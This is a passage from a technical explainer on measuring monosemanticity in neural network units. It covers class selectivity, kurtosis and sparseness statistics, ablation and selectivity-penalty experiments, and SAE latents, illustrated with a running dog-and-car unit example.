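Zhang and Wang interpret the lower scores as hidden polysemanticity, but ranking accuracy doesn't measure how many concepts a unit responds to. Suppose the three examples for the dog-and-car unit are a dog, a car and one of the scattered images. The description "dogs" identifies the strongest example but leaves the order of the other two to chance, for a score of 50%. "Dogs strongly, cars weakly" gives the full order and scores 100%, although the unit still responds to two unrelated concepts. Conversely, a monosemantic latent can score badly if its description omits what makes it fire more strongly.

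Their experiment with known concepts is better evidence. In 210 SAEs trained on synthetic data, they measured how much of each latent's firing fell within a single concept. This measure didn't use a language model or penalise latents for missing part of the concept. The most dominant latents did worse on it too, after they corrected for how common each concept was. This directly supports the claim about polysemanticity, but only for SAEs with at most 1,024 latents trained on synthetic data.

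## Class selectivity and kurtosis

The class selectivity index and kurtosis are older statistics that can be computed from recorded activations with simple arithmetic, whereas scoring a written explanation takes many language model calls per unit. Only the index needs class labels, which many image datasets include. Both statistics take little enough compute to run on every unit in a network, but a high value of either is weak evidence that a unit represents one concept.

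### The class selectivity index

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, adapted their index from systems neuroscience, where researchers use similar formulas to compare a cell's response to its preferred stimulus with its response to others. They average a unit's activation over the images of each class and compute

selectivity = (μₘₐₓ − μᵣₑₛₜ) / (μₘₐₓ + μᵣₑₛₜ)

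where μₘₐₓ is the mean for the class with the highest mean and μᵣₑₛₜ is the mean over all other classes. The index is 0 if every class has the same mean and 1 if the unit is active for only one class. This range requires activations that are never negative, which a ReLU guarantees. If a unit without an activation function averaged 0.3 for one class and −0.2 for the rest, its index would be 5.

The dog-and-car unit averages 240/500 = 0.48 on dogs and 70/9,500 = 0.0074 on everything else, so its index is 0.97. This is close to the maximum, even though 40% of the unit's firings are not on dogs and it does not fire on 76% of dogs.

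A unit can score high on the index while missing most examples of a class, because the class mean can be low and still be far above the others. A unit that fires on a single image out of 10,000 scores 1, the maximum. The index also understates the effect of a second class that activates the unit, because it averages that class with all the other non-preferred classes. A unit that responds equally to two of *n* classes and to no others scores (*n* − 2)/*n*, which is 0.90 for 20 classes and 0.998 for 1,000.

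A unit that rarely fires can get a fairly high score by chance. If a unit fires equally strongly on ten random images from our dataset, there is a 93% chance that at least two of them belong to the same class, which gives the unit an index of at least 0.65.

Conversely, a monosemantic unit can have a low index if it responds to something many classes share, as the grass unit in the first section does. Suppose 10 of the 20 classes are furry animals, and a unit fires equally on all their images and on nothing else. The unit is monosemantic for "fur", but its index is only 0.36.

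Morcos and colleagues acknowledge that a unit with a little information about every class would have low class selectivity. They therefore repeated their analyses with *mutual information*, which measures how much a unit's activation reveals about an image's class. The fur unit provides 1 bit because it halves the number of possible classes, while the dog-and-car unit provides about 0.08 bits because it is inactive on 98% of images. Mutual information therefore ranks these two units in the opposite order from class selectivity.

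Class selectivity and mutual information can also rank trained networks differently. Morcos and colleagues compared convolutional networks with and without batch normalisation, the rescaling of activations during training. Channels in the networks with batch normalisation had lower class selectivity but higher mutual information with the class. Someone who used only the selectivity index might wrongly conclude that these channels carried less information about the class.

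### Why counts of "object detectors" disagree

*Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* applied several selectivity measures to the same AlexNet units. Five of them give these results for the dog-and-car unit:

| Measure | What it computes | Result for "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| Localist selectivity | Whether every image of the class activates the unit more than every other image | No |
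| Precision | Share of the top 60 images that belong to one class | 1.00 |
| Class selectivity | Difference between class means divided by their sum | 0.97 |
| Sensitivity without errors | Share of the class that activates the unit more than every image outside it | 0.24 |
| Maximum informedness | Highest value, over all thresholds, of the share of the class above the threshold minus the share of other images above it | 0.24 |

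The paper used 721,536 ImageNet photographs that AlexNet had classified correctly. Of the 2,239 units examined in the last hidden layer, 1,487 had a class selectivity above 0.9, 14 had a precision above 0.9, and none were localist. The number of "object detectors" in the layer therefore depends on which measure is used to define them.

The class selectivity count is so high because the index compares a unit's mean activation for its preferred class with its mean for the other 999 classes. The index exceeds 0.9 whenever the first mean is more than 19 times the second. If the classes are equally large, the preferred class could then account for as little as 19/(19 + 999), or about 1.9%, of the unit's total activation.

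Precision depends on a tiny part of the data. The monarch unit described earlier had a precision of 0.98, but its top 60 images included only 59 of the 1,241 monarchs. Sensitivity without errors depends on the one image from outside the class that activates the unit most, so a single mislabelled photograph at the top could reduce it to zero. The best unit in the network reached only 0.08 without errors. Mislabelled photographs probably don't explain the low scores, since allowing 5% errors gave a similar pattern.

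Like the AUC in an earlier section, maximum informedness can be high for a rare class even when most images above the threshold belong to other classes. The highest-scoring unit reached 0.91, again for monarchs. The paper reports that over 99% of the images above the threshold that gave this score were not monarchs. Its other figures allow at most about 98%, which is still nearly all of them. If 9% of the non-monarchs pass the threshold, they outnumber all the monarchs by about 52 to 1.

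The measures can even give different classes for the same unit. In the paper, people also viewed synthetic images that strongly activated each unit. For one unit, they described these images as dogs, and the photograph that activated the unit most showed a flat-coated retriever, but the class with the highest mean activation was "monitor". A class can have the highest mean because many of its images activate the unit moderately, even if none is among the images that activate it most.

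The paper acknowledges that what counts as a detector is partly a matter of definition. Under one standard it considers, a unit is a detector if, at some threshold, it fires on most images of the class and most of the images it fires on belong to that class. The dog-and-car unit fails this standard because it never fires on more than 24% of dogs. Units can meet even the strict localist standard. The paper cites earlier work in which small recurrent networks trained to remember several words at once developed units for individual letters.

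The evidence supports the paper's conclusion that AlexNet's hidden units are poor detectors of whole object classes, but is less informative about whether they are monosemantic. The paper suggests that the monarch unit responds to some unknown feature that is more common in monarchs than in other classes. If that feature were something such as a pattern of orange and black, the unit could detect it perfectly and still do badly on every strict test for monarchs.

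### Kurtosis and Treves–Rolls sparseness

Other statistics describe the shape of a unit's activation histogram and need no classes. For activations *a*₁ to *a*ₙ with mean *ā*,

kurtosis = (1/*n*) Σᵢ (*a*ᵢ − *ā*)⁴ / [(1/*n*) Σᵢ (*a*ᵢ − *ā*)²]²

A Gaussian, or bell-shaped, distribution has a kurtosis of 3. Many papers subtract 3 and report the result as *excess kurtosis*. High values mean that rare, extreme activations account for much of the variation.

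The dog-and-car unit has a variance of 0.0535 and a fourth central moment of 0.186, so its kurtosis is 0.186/0.0535², or about 65. The fourth power makes the statistic very sensitive to outliers. If one of the silent images had an activation of 20 instead, the kurtosis would rise to about 1,840.

*Treves–Rolls sparseness*, named after the neuroscientists Alessandro Treves and Edmund Rolls, is the squared mean divided by the mean of the squares:

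sparseness = [(1/*n*) Σᵢ *a*ᵢ]² / [(1/*n*) Σᵢ *a*ᵢ²]

Despite the name, lower sparseness values mean sparser activity. For a unit that is either off or on at a fixed level, sparseness equals the share of inputs on which it fires. The dog-and-car unit fires on 2% of images but has a sparseness of 0.018 rather than 0.02, because its activations are uneven.

Kurtosis also largely reflects how rarely a unit fires. For an on-off unit that fires on a share *p* of inputs,

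kurtosis = 1/[*p*(1 − *p*)] − 3

which is about 1,000 for a unit that fires on one input in 1,000. The daylight unit from the first section, which fires on 60% of images, has a kurtosis of only 1.2, even though it is monosemantic.

### Why a histogram cannot establish meaning

The proof takes two steps:

1. Kurtosis and Treves–Rolls sparseness are built from sums over all inputs, and the order of the terms does not affect a sum.
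2. Reassigning the same activations to different inputs only reorders the terms, so both statistics stay the same.

Shuffling the dog-and-car unit's activations among the 10,000 images would make it fire on 200 random images but leave its kurtosis at 65. Even a high kurtosis therefore cannot show that the inputs that activate a unit have anything in common. The class selectivity index does not have this flaw, since the same shuffle would typically reduce it from 0.97 to around 0.25.

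The argument doesn't rule out a correlation between kurtosis and interpretability. A network computes its activations from the content of its inputs, so a trained unit is unlikely to behave like a shuffled one. Whether kurtosis is a useful clue in practice depends on the kinds of units networks contain.

### Why kurtosis might still be a clue

Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, give a reason to expect kurtosis to correlate with interpretability. If a layer holds many properties in superposition, the activation along an arbitrary direction is a sum of small contributions from many of them. If these contributions are independent, the sum is roughly Gaussian by the central limit theorem. The activation along a direction that mainly tracks one rare property should instead be near zero most of the time and occasionally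 very large, which gives it high kurtosis.

A simple case shows the size of the effect. If *N* independent properties contribute equally to a unit, and each has an excess kurtosis of κ, the unit's excess kurtosis is κ/*N*. For a property that is present in 1% of inputs, always at the same strength, κ is 95:

| What the unit responds to | Excess kurtosis |
|---|---|
| One property, present in 1% of inputs | 95 |
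| Two such properties | 47.5 |
| One property, present in 2% of inputs | 45 |
| 100 properties, each present in 1% of inputs | 0.95 |

Kurtosis clearly separates the mixture of 100 properties from the other units. But the unit with two unrelated triggers scores slightly higher than the monosemantic unit whose property is twice as common. Kurtosis can therefore identify directions dominated by a few rare properties, but it can't distinguish one property from two.

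The argument also applies only before the activation function. Suppose a unit adds up so many properties that the sum is perfectly Gaussian, and a ReLU with a negative bias then zeroes every value less than two standard deviations above the mean. The output has a kurtosis of about 190, nearly three times that of the dog-and-car unit, even though the unit is as mixed as possible. A ReLU's bias can create heavy tails by itself, so kurtosis values measured before and after an activation function are not comparable.

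### Correlations with interpretability

Cunningham and colleagues tested their idea on SAE latents from small Pythia language models by correlating properties of each latent's activations with its explanation score. The correlations are 0.24 for kurtosis and 0.19 for *skew*, a measure of asymmetry, in the paper's text, but 0.15 and 0.20 in its table. All four are weak, since even a correlation of 0.24 means kurtosis accounts for only about 6% of the variation in scores.

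Some of that correlation may come from the test itself. Half of the text fragments used for scoring were among those that activated the latent most, and half were random. As with the simulation scores in the previous section, a predictor can raise its score just by telling the two groups apart, and heavy tails widen the difference between them. Cunningham and colleagues raised a similar concern about explanation scores in general, and found much lower scores when they used only random fragments.

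In image models, Zimmermann and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between sparsity and people's accuracy. Their two sparsity measures reflect how rarely a unit fires but not how heavy the tails of its activation distribution are. With about 84 units per model, a correlation must exceed roughly 0.21 to be significant at the 5% level. The result rules out a strong relationship but doesn't contradict a weak one, such as Cunningham and colleagues found.

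Klindt and colleagues found a link between interpretability and a different kind of sparseness, but the link is partly a result of how they measured the two. They arranged images on a map so that similar ones lay close together, then measured how tightly the images that most activated each unit clustered on it. Unlike kurtosis, this measure depends on *which* images activate the unit. Units with tighter clusters scored higher on the researchers' interpretability index. That index is the average similarity of a unit's top five images, and the map used the same type of similarity, so some correlation was almost inevitable.

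*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) identifies neurons that have close counterparts in copies of the same model trained from different random starting weights. Across 100 million tokens, these "universal" neurons had very high skew and kurtosis, while the others typically had a skew near 0 and a kurtosis near 3, like a Gaussian. The paper measured activations before the activation function, so the function cannot have created the heavy tails. It describes this pattern as expected of monosemantic neurons. That is reasonable, but these statistics alone can't confirm that a neuron is monosemantic, because a neuron with two rare triggers could show the same pattern and recur across models.

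### Kurtosis and local patterns in text

*ICA Lens* (Liu and Han, 2026) offers an explanation for why kurtosis and explanation scores might be related. Liu and Han applied *independent component analysis* (ICA) to GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B. ICA is a classical method that looks for directions along which data are as far from Gaussian as possible.

For each direction, or *component*, they measured the *effective receptive field*, which is the average length of text needed to reproduce its response. They took tokens that strongly activated the component and ran the model on each token alone, then on the token and the one before it, and so on up to 11 tokens. They recorded the length of the shortest text that kept the component among the 15 strongest, with the same sign, and averaged this length over about 20 examples.

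Components with higher kurtosis tended to need less context, with rank correlations between −0.41 and −0.50 in the three models. A component for the word "after" needed only the token itself and had an excess kurtosis of 298. One for the repetition of an earlier section header needed 7.7 tokens on average and had an excess kurtosis of 23.

Liu and Han argue that short patterns are easier to describe because a few top examples show the whole trigger. Such examples reveal less about a component that depends on text far back in a document. This account is plausible, but they acknowledge that it rests on correlations. It also implies that kurtosis may be a better indicator of how simple a component's trigger is than of how meaningful it is.

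Manual labels show that a component can have a clear meaning without a very high kurtosis. A component for the language of video games had an excess kurtosis of 31, about a tenth of that of the "after" component, yet annotators were highly confident in both labels. The games component responded strongly to test sentences such as advice about fighting a dragon before a teammate was ready, but hardly at all to similar sentences about leaving before dinner.

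The link with short patterns also limits what a high kurtosis shows about training. SAEs find single-word latents even in networks with random weights, and these latents will have a high kurtosis if their word is rare.

### Screening units and comparing bases

Kurtosis is a reasonable way to decide which units to inspect first, because it requires one pass through the data and no labels. A very high value indicates that a few rare inputs dominate, and looking at those inputs will show whether they share a theme or are outliers. A low value is not a good reason to discard a unit, since the daylight unit would be among the first discarded. Selecting only the units with the highest values would also favour units that respond to single words and short phrases over those that respond to broader concepts.

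Kurtosis is more informative about a whole set of directions. Liu and Han compared the kurtosis of random directions, SAE directions and ICA components in the same layers, using a million token positions for each model. They first scaled every activation vector to the same length, which reduced the influence of extreme tokens. Activations along random directions were close to Gaussian, SAE directions had higher kurtosis, and ICA components had the highest.

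ICA's lead is unsurprising because the method searches for high-kurtosis directions. The result for SAEs is more interesting because their training doesn't directly reward kurtosis. It shows that the directions SAEs find are not arbitrary, though it doesn't show that they correspond to concepts.

Further evidence suggests that searching for non-Gaussian directions finds useful ones. Cunningham and colleagues tested several alternatives to SAEs, including ICA, individual coordinates, random directions and principal components (directions of high variance), and found ICA's directions the most interpretable of these. Liu and Han found that a few ICA components predicted labelled concepts about as well as a few latents from public SAEs, and better than principal components did. Because these tests measure interpretability and usefulness separately from kurtosis, they support ICA better than its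 kurtosis values do.

Kurtosis can also be calculated from a neuron's weights, without a probe dataset. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) multiplies a neuron's outgoing weights by the vector of every token in the vocabulary and takes the kurtosis of the results. A high value means the neuron strongly affects the prediction of only a few tokens. In Llama-2-7B and OLMo-7B, weight vectors that earlier work had linked to concepts stood out clearly on this measure, and the paper uses it to split mixed neurons into clearer directions. The shuffling argument applies here too. A neuron that promotes ten names of fruit and one that promotes ten unrelated words can have the same kurtosis, so someone still has to read the tokens.

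The class selectivity index is useful for the narrower purpose of finding candidate units for a particular class. Reporting a candidate's specificity and sensitivity as well takes little extra work, since all three are computed from the same activations and labels.

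## Whether selective units matter to the network

Class selectivity and kurtosis depend only on a unit's activations, so neither shows whether the network makes any use of the unit. Yet researchers usually look for selective units because they want to explain the network. Their reasoning often runs like this:

1. Selective units are easy to interpret.
2. Units that are easy to interpret reveal how the network works.
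3. The network therefore depends on its selective units.

The second step assumes that selective units matter to the network, since units it could do without would reveal little about how it works. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, argue that researchers too rarely check whether a unit is responsible for a distinct part of the network's behaviour. Checking this requires intervening on the unit.

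### Removing one unit or many

*Ablation* fixes a unit's activation at a constant, usually zero or the unit's mean, so that it no longer depends on the input. The resulting drop in performance measures the unit's importance. In *single ablation*, researchers remove one unit, record the drop, and restore the unit before removing the next. In *cumulative ablation*, they remove more and more units without restoring any.

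The choice of constant affects the result. Morcos and colleagues found that zero did less damage than the mean in convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They used zero in their main experiments.

Setting a unit to zero changes the output only on inputs where the unit fires. The dog-and-car unit fires on 200 of the 10,000 images, so removing it could lower overall accuracy by at most 2 percentage points, although accuracy on dogs could fall by up to 24 points. The daylight unit from the first section fires on 6,000 images, so removing it could lower overall accuracy by up to 60 points. Judging a unit's importance by the drop in overall accuracy therefore favours units that fire often, and these tend not to be selective for one class.

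Redundancy can hide a unit's role completely. Suppose two units each output 1 on every dog and 0 on everything else, and the next layer detects a dog when their sum exceeds 0.5. Removing either unit alone changes nothing, so both look useless under single ablation, but removing both makes the network miss every dog. Cumulative ablation eventually removes both, but if the order is random, this happens on average only after two-thirds of the layer is gone, when much else has failed too. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) found this kind of redundancy in trained networks, with different single units representing the same property.

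### Selectivity and overall damage

Morcos and colleagues removed single units from three networks: a small one trained on handwritten digits (MNIST), an 11-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, and a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. They compared each unit's class selectivity with how removing it affected the network's test loss.

On MNIST, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it was 0.095, and removing many of the highly selective units had little effect. On CIFAR-10 the correlation was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to do less damage. In the ImageNet network, removing selective channels did no more damage than removing unselective ones. Results were similar for mutual information, which can also be high for units that respond to many classes.

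The correlation of −0.428 between selectivity and damage pools all the layers of the CIFAR-10 networks. Selectivity rose with depth and damage fell, which would produce a negative correlation even if the two were unrelated within every layer. In the results for separate layers, which are better evidence, early layers accounted for most of the negative correlation, and selectivity and damage were unrelated in later layers.

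Morcos and colleagues also suggested that highly selective units may harm a network, partly because batch normalisation made networks more robust to cumulative ablation and their channels less selective. This evidence is weaker because batch normalisation changes many other things about a network.

### Damage to single classes

In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) ran similar experiments but also recorded accuracy for each class. They used AlexNet and ResNet-18, trained on ImageNet or Places, which has 365 scene classes.

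Removing one AlexNet unit that responds to beds lowered overall accuracy on Places from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 points for "youth hostel" and 15 points for "bedroom". Removing a unit that responds to waterfalls lowered accuracy for "waterfall" by 50 points. With 365 equally large classes, a 50-point drop in one class lowers overall accuracy by 0.14 points. For more than half of the units in AlexNet's last convolutional layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy for at least one class by more than 10 points.

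The largest of 365 class losses will be fairly high by chance, even for a unit with no special role. To control for this, Zhou and colleagues rotated the layer's activations at random, set one rotated coordinate to zero and rotated back. The largest class losses were smaller for these random directions than for units, so the units' specialised roles are not just an effect of picking the worst class.

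It is less clear that the selective units have these roles. Zhou and colleagues describe the correlation between selectivity and the largest class loss as particularly strong. Barrett, Morcos and Macke (2018), in *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks*, report it as about −0.22 and call it relatively weak. A loss counts as a negative change, so the negative correlation means that removing a more selective unit tends to do more damage. This rank correlation accounts for only about 5% of the variation in ranks. Some highly selective units were critical for a class, but many were unimportant.

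Selectivity is better at predicting which class loses the most accuracy when a unit is removed than at predicting how much accuracy is lost. Zhou and colleagues trained a simple classifier on each unit's selectivity for all 365 classes. On two networks not used in training, the classifier correctly predicted the most damaged class for 38% of units, compared with 0.3% for random guessing. Using each unit's overlap with labelled concepts instead of its selectivity gave 39%.

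### Removing sets of units

Removing several units together reduces the problem of redundancy. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* did this with the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, trained on Places. For each class, it ranked the units by the damage their removal did on training images, then removed whole sets and tested the network on new images. For "ski resort", the results were:

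| Units removed | Telling ski resorts from other scenes (chance is 50%) | Accuracy over all 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The 492 least important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The pattern held for the other classes. Removing a class's top 20 units reduced accuracy on that class to 53.0% on average, and removing the other 492 reduced it by only 3.6 points.

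The four most important units for ski resorts responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees. Removing just these four lowered accuracy to 64.0%. None of them detects ski resorts specifically, and snow or trees appear in many kinds of scene. Across the layer, units that were among the top four for more classes also matched labelled concepts better, as measured by IoU. A unit can therefore be interpretable and important without being selective for one class.

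The ski-resort experiment chose units by how much damage removing them did, so it shows that the network relies on a few units for most of its ability to recognize a class, not that interpretable units matter in general. A second experiment chose units by their interpretability. It removed the 20 units that best matched trees from one layer of a network that generates pictures of churches. Across 10,000 generated pictures, the area covered by trees fell by 53.3%. The buildings stayed, and walls that the trees had hidden became visible. Nearly half of the tree area remained, so other units must also contribute to generating trees.

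Switching units on can also reveal their role. Forcing 20 door units to a high activation added doors to buildings, especially where there was already a window, but almost never to trees or the sky. The effect of these units therefore depends on the rest of the picture.

### Training with a penalty on selectivity

Ablation can't show whether a network needs to *learn* selective units, because it removes a unit from a network whose other weights developed alongside it. A network trained without such units might have found another solution. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, tested this by adding a term to the training loss:

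loss = cross-entropy − α*S*

*S* = (1/*L*) Σₗ (1/*U*ₗ) Σᵤ *SI*ᵤ

Cross-entropy is the usual measure of classification error. *L* is the number of convolutional layers, *U*ₗ the number of channels in layer *l*, and *SI*ᵤ the class selectivity index of channel *u*. Averaging within each layer first keeps wide layers from dominating. Training lowers the loss, so a positive α rewards selectivity and a negative α penalises it. The output layer is exempt because a classifier's outputs must be selective.

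They trained 20 copies of each network at each setting. For a ResNet-18 on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, the averages were:

| α | Mean selectivity | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.35 | 51.6% |
| −1 | 0.22 | 53.6% |
| −3 | 0.12 | Not significantly different from α = 0 |

Of the penalties tested, α = −1 gave the highest accuracy. Stronger penalties lowered accuracy, and the loss grew once mean selectivity fell below about 0.10. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-20 kept its accuracy when selectivity fell by a factor of 2.5 and lost about two points when it fell by a factor of 20. Rewarding selectivity reduced accuracy far more than penalizing it. The ResNet-18 lost accuracy even at the smallest reward tested, and at α = 5 its accuracy was about 25%.

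A network could satisfy the penalty by moving selectivity from single channels to combinations of channels. To check for this, Leavitt and Morcos first compared penalised and ordinary networks with a method that ignores rotations and other linear changes of coordinates. The penalised networks resembled one another more than they resembled ordinary networks, so the penalty had done more than change the coordinates. Second, they searched for the combination of channels with the highest selectivity. This maximum fell as the penalty increased, except in the last two convolutional layers, where it hardly changed, so some class selectivity may have moved into combinations there.

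The index can also fall just because a unit's activations all shift by a constant. If every activation of the dog-and-car unit rose by 1, its selectivity would fall from 0.97 to 0.19, although the next layer could subtract the 1 again. Such shifts don't affect the first check, so they can't explain the whole result, but they may account for part of the reduction in selectivity.

The experiment is good evidence that these image classifiers don't need units devoted to single classes. It doesn't show whether they need units devoted to single concepts, since a unit can respond to a single concept and still have a low index, as the fur unit from the previous section does.

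### Selectivity early in training

Networks develop class-selective units even though they can perform well with far fewer of them. To find out why, Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, tracked selectivity in ResNet-50 through 90 passes over ImageNet. Selectivity rose sharply during the first pass. It fell over the next few passes in the early and middle layers but stayed high in the last group of layers.

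They then removed channels cumulatively, starting with the most selective, at different points in training. In most of the early and middle layers, this did more damage in the first few passes than later, but removing channels in random order did even more damage throughout training. Removing selective channels did more damage than removing random ones only in the last group of layers.

Training with the penalty gives stronger evidence. Ranadive and colleagues applied it to the early and middle layers with α = −20. The network performed significantly worse throughout training when the penalty was active from the start, but its accuracy was close to that of an ordinary network when the penalty began after the first pass or later.

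This suggests that class-selective channels help a network start learning. They don't seem indispensable, because when the penalty ended after the first few passes, networks slowly recovered over more than 20 passes. A penalty this strong might also disrupt the first pass for reasons unrelated to selectivity, and at α = −1 the penalty's timing made little difference. An equally strong penalty on an unrelated property would help separate these explanations.

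### Selective for a class or for a concept

The results on class selectivity may not apply to units selective for a simpler property, such as a colour or a curve. Morcos and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test this. Leavitt and Morcos cite a 2018 experiment by Ukita in which removing units highly selective for edge orientation did more damage than removing less selective ones. The snow and tree units in VGG-16 also suggest that concept selectivity matters more than class selectivity.

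In their position paper, Leavitt and Morcos outline a direct test of whether selective units matter to a network. Researchers would remove units selective for a property such as curvature and measure the damage only on images with curved objects. If the network needs the selectivity of single units, the damage should increase with the selectivity of the units removed. Researchers would also remove directions that combine several units. If removing those did more damage, the network would depend more on combinations than on single units.

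### Language models and SAE latents

Early results on language models were mixed. According to Leavitt and Morcos, Dalvi and colleagues found in 2019 that removing units selective for linguistic properties did more damage than removing less selective ones. Also in 2019, Donnelly and Roegiest found no clear effect from removing a well-known neuron that tracks whether a text is positive or negative.

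Work from 2025 and 2026 mostly concerns SAE latents, which are not part of the original network. To remove one, researchers subtract its contribution from the layer's activation vector:

*x* → *x* − *f*ᵢ(*x*) *d*ᵢ

This leaves everything else in *x* unchanged, including the part that the SAE fails to reconstruct.

*From Correlation to Cause* (2026) found latents in a language model that correlated strongly with task variables and whose removal changed the output in the expected direction. However, the most selective latents did not have the largest effects, which the paper attributes to overlapping pathways that each carry part of the information. It also describes "selective-but-inert" latents, which are strongly selective but whose removal has no effect. Redundancy could also explain the lack of effect, so a latent that looks inert when removed alone may still contribute.

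A latent that responds to only one concept can still affect several. In *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2026), latents and similar units typically responded to only one concept, but each concept was spread over many of them. *Steering* a unit (artificially changing its activation to influence the output) often affected many concepts.

*Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) compared whole SAEs and found almost no relationship between an SAE's interpretability score and how much its steering improved when researchers selected suitable latents (a rank correlation of −0.07). This correlation is between SAE averages, so it doesn't show whether a more interpretable latent has a larger effect than a less interpretable one in the same SAE. It also uses the gain from selecting latents rather than the final steering performance, and an SAE that steers well without selection has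 less room to improve.

*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026), which matched latents to 22 known features, found the opposite. It measured causal effect as the ratio of how much removing a latent changed its own feature to how much it changed everything else. The closer a latent's direction was to its feature's direction, the higher this ratio tended to be (a correlation of 0.66 with the ratio's logarithm). The calculation pools a good SAE, whose median ratio was 169, with a deliberately poor one, whose median was 0, so much of the correlation may reflect the difference between the two. In the poor SAE, one latent had a cosine similarity of 0.92 with its feature, enough to count as a match, but it never fired when the feature appeared alone, so removing it could not have had any effect.

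Predictions of causal effect are more accurate when they take the rest of the network into account. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) compared two ways to predict whether removing a latent would raise or lower an output in four language models, including GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B. One used the gradient, which measures how the output responds to a small change in the latent. The other used a probe, a simple classifier trained on activations. The gradient predicted the right direction far more often. This would be expected if activations reveal what a latent responds to but not how later layers use it.

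Paulo and Belrose make the same point about explanation scores, which they describe as entirely correlational. A causal version would test whether a description predicts the effects of intervening on the latent. They also suggest replacing a model's true latent activations with ones predicted from examples or descriptions. If the model then performed almost as well, the predictions would have captured most of what the model uses.

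### Two criteria for monosemanticity

*Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* (2026) argues that a unit's causal role is part of what makes it monosemantic. The paper lists five criteria that researchers use:

- The unit fires on a coherent set of inputs.
- It reliably detects a particular concept.
- A short description captures its behaviour.
- It plays a single causal role in the model's computation.
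- It can't be split into smaller components.

A unit can pass one of these tests and fail another. The paper argues that this is less of a contradiction than it seems, because the criteria have different purposes. Some provide inconclusive evidence that a unit is monosemantic, and others describe what makes a unit easy for people to understand. Only two conditions actually constitute monosemanticity:

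1. The unit maps onto a single causally relevant variable in the model's computation.
2. Decomposing it further does not improve the explanation at the chosen level of detail.

Activations alone can't show whether the first condition holds, because the network could use the same activations in different ways. Let *a* be the dog-and-car unit's activation. The next layer could compute ReLU(*a* − 1), which is 1 for the dogs that activate the unit and 0 for all other images. Later weights could form *a* − 2 ReLU(*a* − 1), which is 0 for those dogs and 1 for the cars that activate the unit. If the network used these two numbers for different purposes, the unit would carry two variables. But if the network used *a* only to tell objects from scenery, dogs and cars would have the same role, and the unit could map onto a single variable despite its two triggers.

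Top examples, specificity, sensitivity, IoU, similarity scores, explanation scores, selectivity and kurtosis provide only indirect evidence about whether a unit has one role in the network. Ablation is more direct, but an ordinary ablation shows only that the unit has some effect. To test for a single role, researchers would need to ablate the unit separately on different kinds of input, such as dogs and cars, and compare which outputs change. If nothing changes, other units may be doing the same job, so researchers should also try forcing the unit on.

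More of the measures address the second condition. Clustering a unit's activations, writing several descriptions of it and training a larger SAE all test whether splitting the unit improves the explanation. For the dog-and-car unit, separate labels for the two higher activation levels raise specificity from 0.60 to 1.00. These labels better explain when the unit fires, but they better explain the model's computation only if the model treats dogs and cars differently.

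The answer also depends on the level of detail. Bricken and colleagues' small SAE had one latent for base64 text, while their larger one had three, including one for digits that made another digit less likely as the next token. This split helps explain next-token predictions, but it adds nothing for someone who only wants to know what kind of text the model is reading. The original latent therefore meets the second condition only at the coarser level.

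Under the first condition, the first section's perfect dog detector would not be monosemantic, because its outgoing weights are zero and it therefore has no causal role. It would still qualify under the definition in *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks*, which has no causal condition. Excluding the unit makes sense if the aim is to explain the network's computation, but less sense if the aim is to monitor for dogs, since the unit works for that whether or not the network uses it.
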